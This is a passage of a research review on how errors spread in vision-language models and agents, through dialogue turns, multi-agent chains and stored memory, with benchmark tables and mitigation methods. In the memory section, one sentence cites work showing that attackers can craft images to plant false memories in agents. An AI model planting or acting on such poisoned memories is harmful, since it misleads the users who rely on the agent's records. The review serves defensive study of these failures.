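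Even with these doubts, HIVE is useful evidence that a false premise doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. However, its questions had only two possible answers, and no later step depended on the caption. In one of the robot-grasp examples, the hallucinated caption described a depth image as a robot on wheels, and the model then correctly answered that the object could be grasped. A household robot that kept this caption in its context would start its next step with a false record of a wheeled robot in front of it.

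## False statements carried across dialogue turns and between agents

Software normally sends the model the whole conversation again with every new question. Suppose the robot has wrongly told its owner that the white mug is at the left end of the shelf, and the owner asks what is next to it. The model then receives the photograph, its own false statement and the new question together. Researchers call the context polluted when the input already contains a false statement, whether from the model, a user or another agent.

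### A false description in the first turn

Zhang and colleagues showed snowballing in text in 2023. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the first two-turn test with images. In a pilot study, the researchers asked GPT-4V and two open models to describe pictures. When a description contained a hallucination, they asked a question about it, both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. After the false description, the models repeated the hallucination on more than 59% of the questions that they answered correctly in the fresh conversation.

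The main test, MMHalSnowball, uses false descriptions written by ChatGPT because finding real hallucinations one by one is slow. It has 4,973 questions about real photographs. Each conversation starts with a request to describe the picture, and ChatGPT's false description replaces the tested model's own answer. The model then gets a question whose answer differs between the photograph and the description. Zhong and colleagues also tested the models with an unrelated first turn and with a true description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

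| Model | Question alone | After an unrelated turn | After a true description | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 65.4 | 89.3 | 15.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 74.7 | 93.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 74.6 | 87.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |

All 15 open models lost at least 31 points. The unrelated turn lowered these three models' scores by 0.5 to 6 points, so the longer context can't explain most of the loss. The true description raised scores about as reliably as the false one lowered them. These models seem to take the answer from the text whenever the text contains one, whether or not it is correct. They were especially likely to accept objects that weren't in the picture, following the description in nearly 100% of those cases.

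GPT-4V did much better and sometimes pointed out the mistake in the description. Its loss of 8.5 points probably understates the effect, because the model refused to answer about 12% of the questions when they were asked on their own. It switched to the planted answer on 23% of the questions it had answered correctly.

ChatGPT chose what to falsify in the planted descriptions without regard to what the tested model has trouble recognizing. A model's own hallucinations are more likely to concern small, dark or ambiguous objects, where the image contradicts a false statement less clearly. Models may therefore handle their own errors worse than the results for planted errors suggest.

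Zhong and colleagues also tried to weaken the influence of the conversation directly. Their software computes the scores for the next word twice, once with the dialogue history $h$ and once without it, and mixes them:

$$z'_w = \alpha\, z_w(v,x) + (1-\alpha)\, z_w(v,h,x)$$

Here $v$ is the image and $x$ is the current question. With $\alpha = 1$, the model would ignore the conversation and could not answer questions such as "What is next to it?". The software therefore raises $\alpha$ only when including the image changes the model's prediction a lot. This increased LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%, less than half its accuracy on the question alone. On a separate task that required a number from earlier in the conversation, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.5%.

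A blunter option is to delete the model's earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on real text conversations and found that answer quality didn't suffer on a large fraction of turns. Much of the history that carries errors forward may therefore be unnecessary, at least in ordinary chat.

### Six turns of misleading questions

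Two turns can't show whether an error grows. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, built 4,992 dialogues of six turns each and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. To make a dialogue, a language model first breaks the content of a photograph into small statements about objects, attributes and relations, which together form the true state $S_{GT}$. The software then replaces one true statement with a plausible false one:

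$$S_{Hall} = (S_{GT} \setminus \{p_{target}\}) \cup \{p'_{hall}\}$$

The replacement might turn a cheetah into a leopard, change red to orange or reverse a spatial relation. Finally, a simulated user and a simulated assistant write the dialogue. Every question has a correct answer based on $S_{GT}$ and a false one based on $S_{Hall}$. The next table gives invented examples for a kitchen shelf where a kettle has replaced the bowl in the false state.

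| Turn | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognising objects and counting | What is at the right end of the shelf? |
| 2 | Finer attributes and positions | Is the mug taller than the object beside it? |
| 3 | Rejecting a false premise | Why is the kettle steaming? |
| 4 | Rejecting it behind a pronoun | What is it made of? |
| 5 | Refusing to reason from it | Since it is steaming, will the coffee be ready soon? |
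| 6 | Returning to the picture | Look closely at the image again. Is there a kettle? |

GPT-5 judged whether each reply had the same meaning as the correct answer, and its verdicts had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. The next table shows the percentage of correct replies for six of the models. The last column gives the share of dialogues in which a model answered all of Turns 3, 4 and 5 correctly.

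| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 32 | 2 | <1 | <1 | 33 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 33 | 57 | 27 | 9 | 69 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 | 37 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 | 42 |

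The models' scores are within eight points of each other at Turn 1, but range from almost zero to 65% at Turn 5. How well a model reads a picture is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will maintain that reading in later turns. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since GLM-4.6V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, scored only 10% at Turn 5. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

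Errors grew across turns in only some of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B rejected the false premise more than half the time when it first appeared, but accepted it more often over the next two turns. GPT-5 stayed near 50% from Turn 3 to Turn 5, so its errors were frequent but didn't increase.

GPT-5's failures also tend to fall in the same dialogues. If its successes at the three turns were independent, it would get all three right in about 12% of dialogues ($0.467 \times 0.519 \times 0.494$), but it did so in 23%. A premise accepted at Turn 3 may carry over to Turns 4 and 5, or some false premises may be harder to spot than others at every turn.

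### Recovery at Turn 6

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the jump at Turn 6 that the dialogue suppresses visual information without destroying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 11% to 74% after being asked to look again, without being given a new image. It could not have recovered the information this way if the dialogue had destroyed it.

The way these models work supports this. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the dialogue, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vectors computed for the image, including any errors in them, are therefore the same at Turn 6 as at Turn 1. Later text can only change how much the model uses them.

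The size of the jump is harder to interpret, because all the models in the table except LLaVA-1.5 scored 9 to 13 points higher at Turn 6 than at Turn 1, which can't be recovery alone. The request to look closely also hints that an earlier answer was wrong, so a model could score by contradicting the last claim without consulting the picture. Making the same request after a truthful dialogue would separate the effect of looking closely from the effect of the hint. Jiang and colleagues make clear that Turn 6 doesn't test whether a model recovers unprompted, as the robot would have to, since its owner hasn't seen the shelf and has no reason to ask for a second look.

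### Planted premises and the model's own mistakes

Each turn asks a different kind of question, so accuracies aren't directly comparable across turns. All the models in the table score between 32% and 39% at Turn 2, before the main false premise appears. Jiang and colleagues suggest that even a short history interferes with grounding, but questions about fine attributes and positions are also harder than questions about which objects are present. Kimi K2.5 did far better at Turn 5 than at Turn 2, which makes the second explanation more convincing. The difficulty of Turn 5 could also account for part of what they call "visual fading", the relative loss of accuracy between Turns 1 and 5. This loss is 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27% for GPT-5 and about zero for Kimi K2.5.

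To check whether the position of the false premise matters, Jiang and colleagues removed Turn 1 or Turn 2 at random. The fall and the recovery then came one turn earlier, with little change in visual fading. This rules out an effect tied to the third turn but not an effect of question type, because the questions kept their order. A six-turn dialogue with a truthful history, like the true descriptions in MMHalSnowball, would have been a better control.

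The false premise at Turn 3 also comes from the user. A model that explains why the kettle is steaming may not have detected a kettle and may only be accepting the question's premise. In Zhou and colleagues' classification, this is an instruction-level hallucination, a different failure from a model building on its own misreading.

Jiang and colleagues leave unclear whether the tested model's history contains its own earlier replies or the scripted false ones, and this affects how to interpret the results after Turn 3. If the history contained its own replies, a model that rejected the kettle at Turn 3 would still have that rejection in its context at Turn 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the premise in 51% of dialogues but kept rejecting it through Turn 5 in only 3%. Such a large reversal is easier to understand if the history contained scripted answers that accepted the kettle. In that case,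 MM-Snowball measures how models treat mistakes attributed to them, as MMHalSnowball does, and provides little evidence of how often a model's own first error would grow. The result is still relevant to a robot with a faulty record in its context. The remedies that Jiang and colleagues tried on two small models, including their own, changed Turn 5 accuracy by less than half a point.

### Visual attention over twenty agent turns

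Many systems divide a task among several agents. One agent might describe the kitchen, a second plan the robot's movements and a third check the plan, with each reading what the others wrote. The planner then receives a sentence like "The white mug is at the left end" as another agent's report.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, measured attention in multi-agent systems built from vision-language models. The share of attention on visual tokens fell from 0.165 at the first agent turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth. Most of the lost attention moved to the instruction tokens, which include the text from earlier agents.

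The models seem to shift attention from the image towards the other agents' text. Dilution by the growing context could explain a drop of this size if the total weight grew by a factor of $0.165/0.063 \approx 2.6$, which is plausible after 20 turns. But dilution alone would reduce the system tokens' share by the same factor, and Yu, Xu and colleagues found that share roughly stable. These results don't show that the shift causes the hallucinations, since visual attention only weakly predicts them even within a single answer.

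Yu, Xu and colleagues sorted visual tokens by how the attention they receive changes across the model's middle layers. Attention rises for some tokens, falls for others, stays low for others, and for a few rises to a single peak and then falls. In their examples, the tokens with a single peak lay on the parts of the picture that the question was about. These tokens fell from 1.22% of visual tokens at the first turn to 0.10% at the twentieth.

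To test whether the peaked tokens matter, they removed tokens from the middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and evaluated it on POPE, where the intact model scored 85.2. Removing a quarter of the peaked tokens lowered the score to 52.9, compared with 78.9 for a quarter of a random set and 84.3 for a quarter of the tokens with constantly low attention. Removing all the peaked tokens lowered it to 25.3. If the score is plain accuracy, that is well below what guessing would achieve on balanced yes-or-no questions, so the removal may have disrupted the model's answers in general as well as hiding the evidence.

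### Passing on visual tokens

The method that Yu, Xu and colleagues built on this finding, ViF, passes some of the visual tokens from one agent to the next along with the text. The software picks out the peaked tokens $\mathcal R$ in the first agent and runs them through a small extra network $f$ together with the instruction $\mathcal I$:

$$\hat{\mathcal R} = f(\mathcal R \oplus \mathcal I)[:n]$$

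Here, $\oplus$ joins the two sequences, and $[:n]$ keeps only the first $n$ vectors, one for each selected token. The software inserts these vectors between the next agent's own visual tokens and its instruction. In the middle layers, it also shifts some attention from the instruction and from visual tokens with constantly low attention to the other visual tokens.

The next agent already has the whole image, so the relayed tokens mostly emphasize the parts its predecessor used. If the predecessor mistook a bowl for a mug, the relay would draw the next agent's attention to the bowl, which could help it notice the error or lead it to make the same one.

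ViF improved average results by 2.4 to 3.8% across six models of about 7 billion parameters each, four ways of connecting the agents and eight benchmarks. Two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, gained slightly more than 4%. With the agents connected in a circle, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on POPE rose from 91.0 to 93.3, a gain small enough for the errors in POPE's labels to matter. Yu, Xu and colleagues also report that ViF cut their own snowballing score, which combines the level of hallucination with how far it spreads, by a third or more.

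Without ViF, results began to worsen at around five agent turns and after 20 were below those of a single agent, whereas with ViF they kept improving. At a single turn, ViF made little difference and some methods designed for single models did better, so its benefit seems to come from the exchange between agents. However, ViF needs access to the models' internal vectors, and an agent can only use relayed tokens that are in a format it can process. A team that combines closed models from different companies therefore can't use ViF, because those models can exchange only text and images.

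### A false number in a chain of text agents

A single false statement is easier to trace in text-only systems because software can search for it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) uses a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. After the researcher's step, the software altered 346 figures across 140 questions, usually by 15 to 40%.

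In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher's text gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst computes a yearly increase from the false number, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves an internally consistent report. A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings caught 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with the filings caught 91.9% in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the final report. In the final report, both checks missed 23.7% of the false figures, although at least one check had caught each figure at some stage. Some of these may have been harmless by then. In another experiment without any checks, about 39% of the altered figures disappeared from the final report.

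Singh and Pawar describe the process as a chain of four states. A false statement starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and is finally invisible. They placed a checking program, or gate, after each of the first three agents. The probability that an error escapes gate $k$ is $s_k$, and the probability that it survives is the product:

$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

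Unlike the two-state chain for a single agent, this one has no repair, since a statement only moves towards invisibility.

The three escape probabilities can overstate how steeply detectability falls. Each gate's catch rate is a share of all 346 figures, so a figure counts as escaped even if it had already left the text. Singh and Pawar also report how many figures were still present at each stage, which allows a rough correction.

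| Gate after | Still in the text (%) | Caught, of all figures (%) | Caught, of those still present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8 | 75.4 | 78 |
| Analyst | 70.2 | 51.7 | 74 |
| Writer | 24.6 | 10.7 | 43 |

By this count, turning a fact into a calculation makes it only slightly harder to find, and most of the loss happens when the writer turns the calculation into prose.

The gates also aren't independent, although the product assumes they are. The first gate caught 75.4% of the figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates mostly found the same errors. The remaining 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. An error that the first gate missed had about a 94% chance of passing the other two.

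With a gate after every agent, 16.2% of the false figures survived in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the same checking program ran only at the end and 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their check at the end had little chance of improving the report, because no agent remained to correct the errors it found. A fair test would send the report back for revision. The gates also had the correct figures to compare with, yet in about a third of the cases where a gate caught an error, agents failed to pass on the correction, and the false figure disappeared without the right one replacing it.

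### A chain that reduced its errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination decreased along chains of text agents instead of snowballing. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They scored hallucination from 0 to 1 by combining a comparison with reference facts and a language model's verdict. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The next agent in a chain corrected or weakened 54.6% of individual claims and made 7.3% worse.

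The fall may be due more to the models than to the chain. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers, 0.418, equals the average for all first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's, 0.272, equals the average for all third agents. The order must therefore have been the same in these runs, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. If LLaMA's writing style gets low scores on this measure, the score would fall at the third step even if LLaMA corrected nothing. When one model revised its own answer, which avoids this problem, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371.

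Factual accuracy also declined slightly along the three-agent chain, from 0.789 to 0.769. The drop in both accuracy and the hallucination score suggests that later agents removed some true details along with the false ones. Jamshidi and colleagues classify 15.2% of the changes as deletions or overcorrections.

Still, there is good reason to expect less snowballing here than in the financial reports. Every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and most models have learned a lot about photosynthesis, so a later agent could check a doubtful claim against that knowledge. Singh and Pawar's writer had no way to check Boeing's costs. Similarly, the robot's planner can't check a claim about the mug if it gets only a sentence. If it also gets the photograph, it can check, but the results of Yu, Xu and colleagues suggest that it may use the photograph less as the messages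 accumulate.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

When several models look at the same picture, their disagreement offers another way to detect errors. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, extend semantic entropy from one model to a group. The software samples ten answers from each of $K$ models and sorts all of them into shared clusters $C_j$ by meaning. The share of model $k$'s answers in each cluster is its opinion $\hat p_k$, and the group's opinion is the average:

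$$\bar p(C_j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k(C_j)$$

The entropy of $\bar p$ is the collective uncertainty, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat p_k) + \text{JSD}$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), measures how much the models' answer distributions differ, and is zero if they are all the same.

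Suppose two models report whether a mug is on the left or right of an image. If each answers "left" half the time and "right" half the time, each has an entropy of 1 bit, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them is 0, and their collective uncertainty is 1 bit. If one always answers "left" and the other always answers "right", each has an entropy of 0, the JSD is 1 bit, and their collective uncertainty is again 1 bit. In the first case, the image is probably unclear, and a better one may help. In the second, at least one model is confidently wrong, which can't be detected from its own semantic entropy.

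Yu, Garcia and colleagues tested groups of three models on science and expert-level questions with images. Collective uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.764 for small open models and 0.906 for larger ones. For commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra, the JSD did best, at 0.819. Strong models may be confident more often, which would make disagreement the more useful signal. The group's most popular answer was also right 5.6 to 13.0 percentage points more often than the average single model.

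The measure did much worse in a system that works in several steps. For each of 100 questions, a text-only model queried three small vision-language models over three rounds and then gave its own answer. It got 63 right, and the highest collective uncertainty over the three rounds predicted its failures with an AUROC of only 0.619. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The measure may have done poorly partly because the text-only model can misinterpret evidence even when all three vision-language models agree on it.

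Agreement is also weak evidence when the models share a bias, such as a tendency to expect kettles in kitchens. In this experiment, the observers did answer separately, because each saw only the image and the current question. If the second observer had been given the first one's report that the mug was on the left, it might have repeated the claim in all ten of its samples. The JSD would then be zero, and the copied error would look like confirmation.

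## Errors written into memory and recalled later

An agent can also reuse a false statement that it saved in an earlier session. The model's context disappears when a session ends, so many agents save notes in an external memory about what they have seen. If the household robot has saved the false note "white mug, left end of shelf", its software can put that note back into the context weeks later, when the owner asks for coffee again and the photograph is gone.

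### Where a memory can fail

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, describe such a memory as four operations:

$$w_t = W(x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, w_t), \qquad C_q = R(q, M_T), \qquad \hat a_q = A(q, C_q)$$

Writing ($W$) turns the text and images of one turn, $x_t$, into a record $w_t$. Updating ($U$) adds the record to the memory $M$ or merges it into an older record about the same thing. When a question $q$ arrives after the last turn $T$, retrieval ($R$) selects a few records $C_q$, and the model uses them to write an answer ($A$). A stage is at fault if its input contains a fact needed for the answer but its output does not. The fault may therefore occur long before anyone notices a wrong answer.

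| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The record omits a fact, gets it wrong or misdescribes the picture | The record puts the mug at the left end |
| Updating | A merge drops a fact, or an outdated fact stays in place | The mug is now in the dishwasher, but the record still has it on the shelf |
| Retrieval | The software misses the right record or adds distracting ones | A request for "my coffee cup" doesn't match the record about the mug |
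| Answering | The model misreads sound records or adds something they don't contain | The record has the mug on the right, but the robot reaches left |

Information lost when a memory is written is the hardest to restore. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 297 memory designs, points out that no retrieval method can recover information that the software discarded earlier. A caption keeps only what the captioning model selected as important at the time. If it reads "a kitchen shelf with some dishes", no later search for a mug on that shelf will find it. Some systems therefore keep the picture with the caption so that the model can look at it again.

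Robots often use a scene graph as memory, a map of objects with links for relations such as "on" or "next to". A scene graph is easier to search and correct than a collection of separate sentences, but Guo and colleagues warn that an error in identifying an object can spread along the links into retrieval and planning. If the robot's software treats a mug and a bowl as one object, every later sighting of the bowl will change the recorded position of the mug.

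When writing to memory, an agent can also add events that never happened. *Agentic Active Omni-Modal Perception for Multi-Hop Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a video from stored descriptions of its segments. One description included an invented shout for everyone to stop. The agent based a causal explanation on the shout and chose the wrong answer. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque showed in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) that attackers can also cause such errors deliberately, by crafting images that plant false memories in agents.

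Jiang, Liao and colleagues studied where ordinary failures begin by examining 467 wrong answers from a memory system built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The questions came from Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of long conversations with images. The researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right, which located the source of 394 failures. Retrieval accounted for 34% of these, writing for 18% and updating for 10%. The other 38% began at the answering stage, when the model had the evidence it needed but still answered incorrectly.

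### What a stored sentence leaves out

When the robot's model samples "mug" for an object that might be a bowl, the software usually saves the sentence without the probabilities. When that sentence is later recalled into the context, token entropy and semantic entropy no longer reflect the earlier uncertainty. UProp can estimate this inherited uncertainty by sampling alternatives to the earlier decision, but the software can't sample them if it saved only the sentence and not the picture.

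Hedged wording preserves uncertainty less reliably than a probability does. The robot might write "what looks like a mug", but the hedge can easily be lost when that record is later merged with one that mentions "the mug".

A general instruction to be doubtful may not help, even when doubt is justified. *V-Mem* (2026) reports an audit of 21 wrong answers to questions that came with a picture. The answering model received only a text description of the picture and the relevant part of an earlier conversation. In all 21 cases the conversation contained the right answer, but the model followed the description. In one case the conversation identified a building as Hagia Sophia, but the model answered "Blue Mosque". Prompting the model to treat the description as a guess corrected almost none of these answers and lowered its average score over 468 questions from 0.895 to 0.745.

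The instruction failed because the description was usually right and often stated the answer explicitly. A warning that applies equally to every description doesn't help the model identify which ones to distrust. Each record or object in memory would need its own reliability estimate.

### Following planted errors to the answer

The 394 traced failures don't show how often a false record leads to a wrong answer, because the sample contained only wrong answers. Jiang, Liao and colleagues therefore took questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered correctly, planted errors in the records each answer relied on, and replayed the rest of the conversation. Any change to a record can alter later outputs by chance, so they also made a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences in the same records.

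| Planted error | Cases | Error still in memory at the end (%) | Wrong answers after the error (%) | Wrong answers after the harmless edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 80 | 45 | 2 |
| Omitted fact | 130 | 65 | 28 | 3 |
| Lost visual detail | 12 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Picture described as something similar | 12 | 17 | 33 | 0 |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 73 | 45 | 0 |

Wrong values did the most measurable harm. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed, the model quoted the false record as evidence, so a cited record is little reason to believe an answer. An owner who asks the robot why it reached left, for example, would get a precise reference to the false record about the shelf.

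The harm depended heavily on what else was in memory. A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record held the fact, but by only 10 when another record or a saved image did. Keeping several records of the same thing should therefore help, as long as they come from separate observations, since notes based on one misreading of the shelf would all put the mug in the same wrong place.

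This is the most direct evidence that errors in memory cause errors in answers. When the researchers corrected only the planted error, 209 of 267 wrong answers became right, and 55 of the remaining 58 were chance changes or also occurred after the harmless edit. The percentages for the two visual rows and the merge row are very rough because each row has only 11 or 12 cases. The same model planted the errors, ran the memory and judged the answers. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

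Two further tests changed what the software retrieved but not the memory itself. The first hid the right records, and 45% of 289 answers were wrong, but this test had no control. The second added the two most similar irrelevant records, and 8% of answers were wrong, the same as when it added the two least similar ones. Both versions added two records, so this comparison doesn't test whether the amount of retrieved material matters.

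MemDoctor has the model check its own memory after each answer. The model lists the facts the answer needs and looks for each one, first in the retrieved records, then in the rest of the memory, then in earlier versions of the records. It repairs the stage where the fact went missing and answers again. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Mem-Gallery rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. The procedure corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. It worked least well when wrong values had been planted in the memory. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of those cases, because the record it checked supported the answer.

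### HaluMem's results by stage

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, measured how often memory systems make such errors when no one has planted them. Their text-only benchmark consists of simulated conversations between an assistant and 20 users whose jobs, health, friends and tastes change over 10 to 20 years. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user, and the long version adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million. Each version has about 15,000 facts to remember and 3,467 questions.

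The benchmark tests three operations separately. For extraction, GPT-4o compares what the system saved from a session with a reference list. For updating, it checks whether the memory reflects a change, such as a promotion. For question answering, GPT-4o answers from the 20 most relevant memories. Each table cell gives the percentage for the medium history, then for the long one.

| System | Facts extracted | Accuracy of saved entries | Updates correct | Answers correct |
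|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Zep | not available | not available | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |

Systems that saved more facts usually also saved more false ones. MemOS made about 72,000 entries from the medium histories, nearly five times the number of reference facts. The simulated assistant sometimes said something false about the user, and the user didn't respond. MemOS kept only 45% of these statements out of its memory in the medium histories and 29% in the long ones. Memobase kept out 81% and 85%, but it also extracted far fewer true facts. The robot would make the same mistake if it told its owner that the mug was on the left,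 got no reply and saved its own statement as a fact.

Most failed updates were omissions. On the medium histories, Mem0 missed 74.0% of updates and made a wrong change in only 0.45% of cases. Every system's rate of wrong changes was below 2%, but Chen and colleagues caution that this low rate proves little, because few updates reached the stage where a wrong change could occur. For example, a system that never saved an old job title has nothing to change. If it did save the title, a missed update leaves the outdated title in memory for the model to read later.

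With the longer histories, every system left more questions unanswered because it lacked the necessary memory. The share of such questions rose most for Mem0, from 27.8% to 54.6%, because it extracted hardly any facts from the longer histories. The share of fabricated or incorrect answers rose for some systems and fell for others, always by less than three percentage points. But the saved entries became less accurate in every system that the extraction test covered.

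In HaluMem, Chen and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate during extraction and updating and then spread to the answers. Their evidence for the spread is that systems with better extraction and updating also tend to answer better. This is a correlation across six systems (the sixth is a variant of Mem0) that differ in many other ways. The planted errors in MemDoctor are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Several members of Chen's team also helped develop MemOS, the best performer in HaluMem, so independent confirmation of the ranking would be useful.

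Newer systems have pushed some of these figures much higher. *MemReader* (2026) reports extracting 96.6% of the facts in the medium histories and making 94.6% of the updates correctly. MemOS still had the highest share of correct answers in that comparison, so better records didn't automatically produce better answers. The study used GPT-4.1-mini both to answer and to judge, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the table. But *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which checks every change to the memory, still missed 48.6% of updates, and *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists updating as its main remaining weakness on the medium histories.

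### Outdated facts and partial retrieval

An answer can contain both the current fact and an outdated one, so a score for correct answers can miss stale memories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that penalises such answers. Its benchmark, Memora, is also text-only and simulates ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarter-long simulation has nearly 2,000 sessions per person and about 1,170 memory operations, 37% of which change or delete something.

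For each question, $P$ is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, and $F$ is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. The score is

$$\max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1-F)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{n_{\text{outdated}}}{n_{\text{current}} + n_{\text{outdated}}}$$

where $n_{\text{current}}$ and $n_{\text{outdated}}$ are the numbers of facts of each kind. If an answer should mention three current facts and omit one outdated fact, then an answer with all four gets $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Under ordinary scoring it would get full marks.

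Across six memory agents, the penalty removed about 12% of the points for current facts after a week of conversations and 29% after three months. Scores also fell over time. A-Mem, which recalled facts best after a week, scored 71.8 out of 100 at that point and 40.8 after three months. On questions requiring reasoning over several memories, no agent scored above 11 after three months.

Uddin and colleagues attribute these problems more to a failure to keep memory coherent and current when facts change often than to limited storage or context length. Longer histories brought larger penalties for outdated facts, which fits this explanation. But longer histories also contained more sessions and facts, and the study didn't vary storage separately from the number of changes. Capacity clearly matters for the language models without a separate memory. Their penalty shrank over time, which the researchers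 attribute to old information no longer fitting into the context.

In the study's own sample of errors, retrieval problems were more common than updating problems. The researchers read 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best agent on each of three tasks. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one, an agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Partial retrieval, in which the agent found only some of the facts it needed, accounted for 50 of the 75 errors: 7 bad recommendations, 18 failures of recall and all 25 failures of reasoning. The breakdown doesn't separate facts the software failed to find from facts it never saved, though the two problems need different fixes.

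Neither benchmark includes the step in which a model misreads a picture. *WorldMemArena* (2026) does include images, and finds that memory systems recall simple visual facts fairly well but do worse on tasks that depend on long histories. Keeping facts current therefore seems to be difficult in visual memory too, where each new fact may itself be a hallucination.

### A score for each object

A mobile robot has an advantage over a chatbot because it sees most objects more than once. In *Remember with Confidence*, Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026) use these repeated views to give each object in a robot's memory an uncertainty score. Their system, UQ-DAAAM, extends DAAAM, which builds a scene graph from a moving camera and attaches a written description to each object.

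UQ-DAAAM selects three views of an object, and a small vision-language model describes the object in each view separately. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector $r_i$ of length 1, so that captions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The software then multiplies each vector by a weight,

$$\gamma_i = e^{\alpha(1-p_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the caption and $\alpha$ is a constant. Captions that the model wrote with less confidence get larger weights. The weighted vectors are the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the object's uncertainty is

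$$u = \ln\det\!\left(Z^{\top}Z + \lambda I\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ keeps the determinant above zero. The determinant measures the squared volume that the vectors span. If the caption vectors all point the same way, they span almost no volume, so the score is low.

Take two views, set both weights to 1 and ignore $\lambda$. If the similarity between the captions is $s$, the score is

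$$u = \ln\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = \ln(1-s^2)$$

"A white ceramic mug" and "a white coffee mug" might have a similarity of 0.9, which gives $\ln 0.19 \approx -1.66$. "A white mug" and "a grey bowl" might have a similarity of 0.3, which gives $\ln 0.91 \approx -0.09$. The second score is higher, indicating more uncertainty about the object. If the average token probability were 0.9 in every caption and $\alpha = 1$, the weights would add 0.4 to both scores and leave the difference unchanged.

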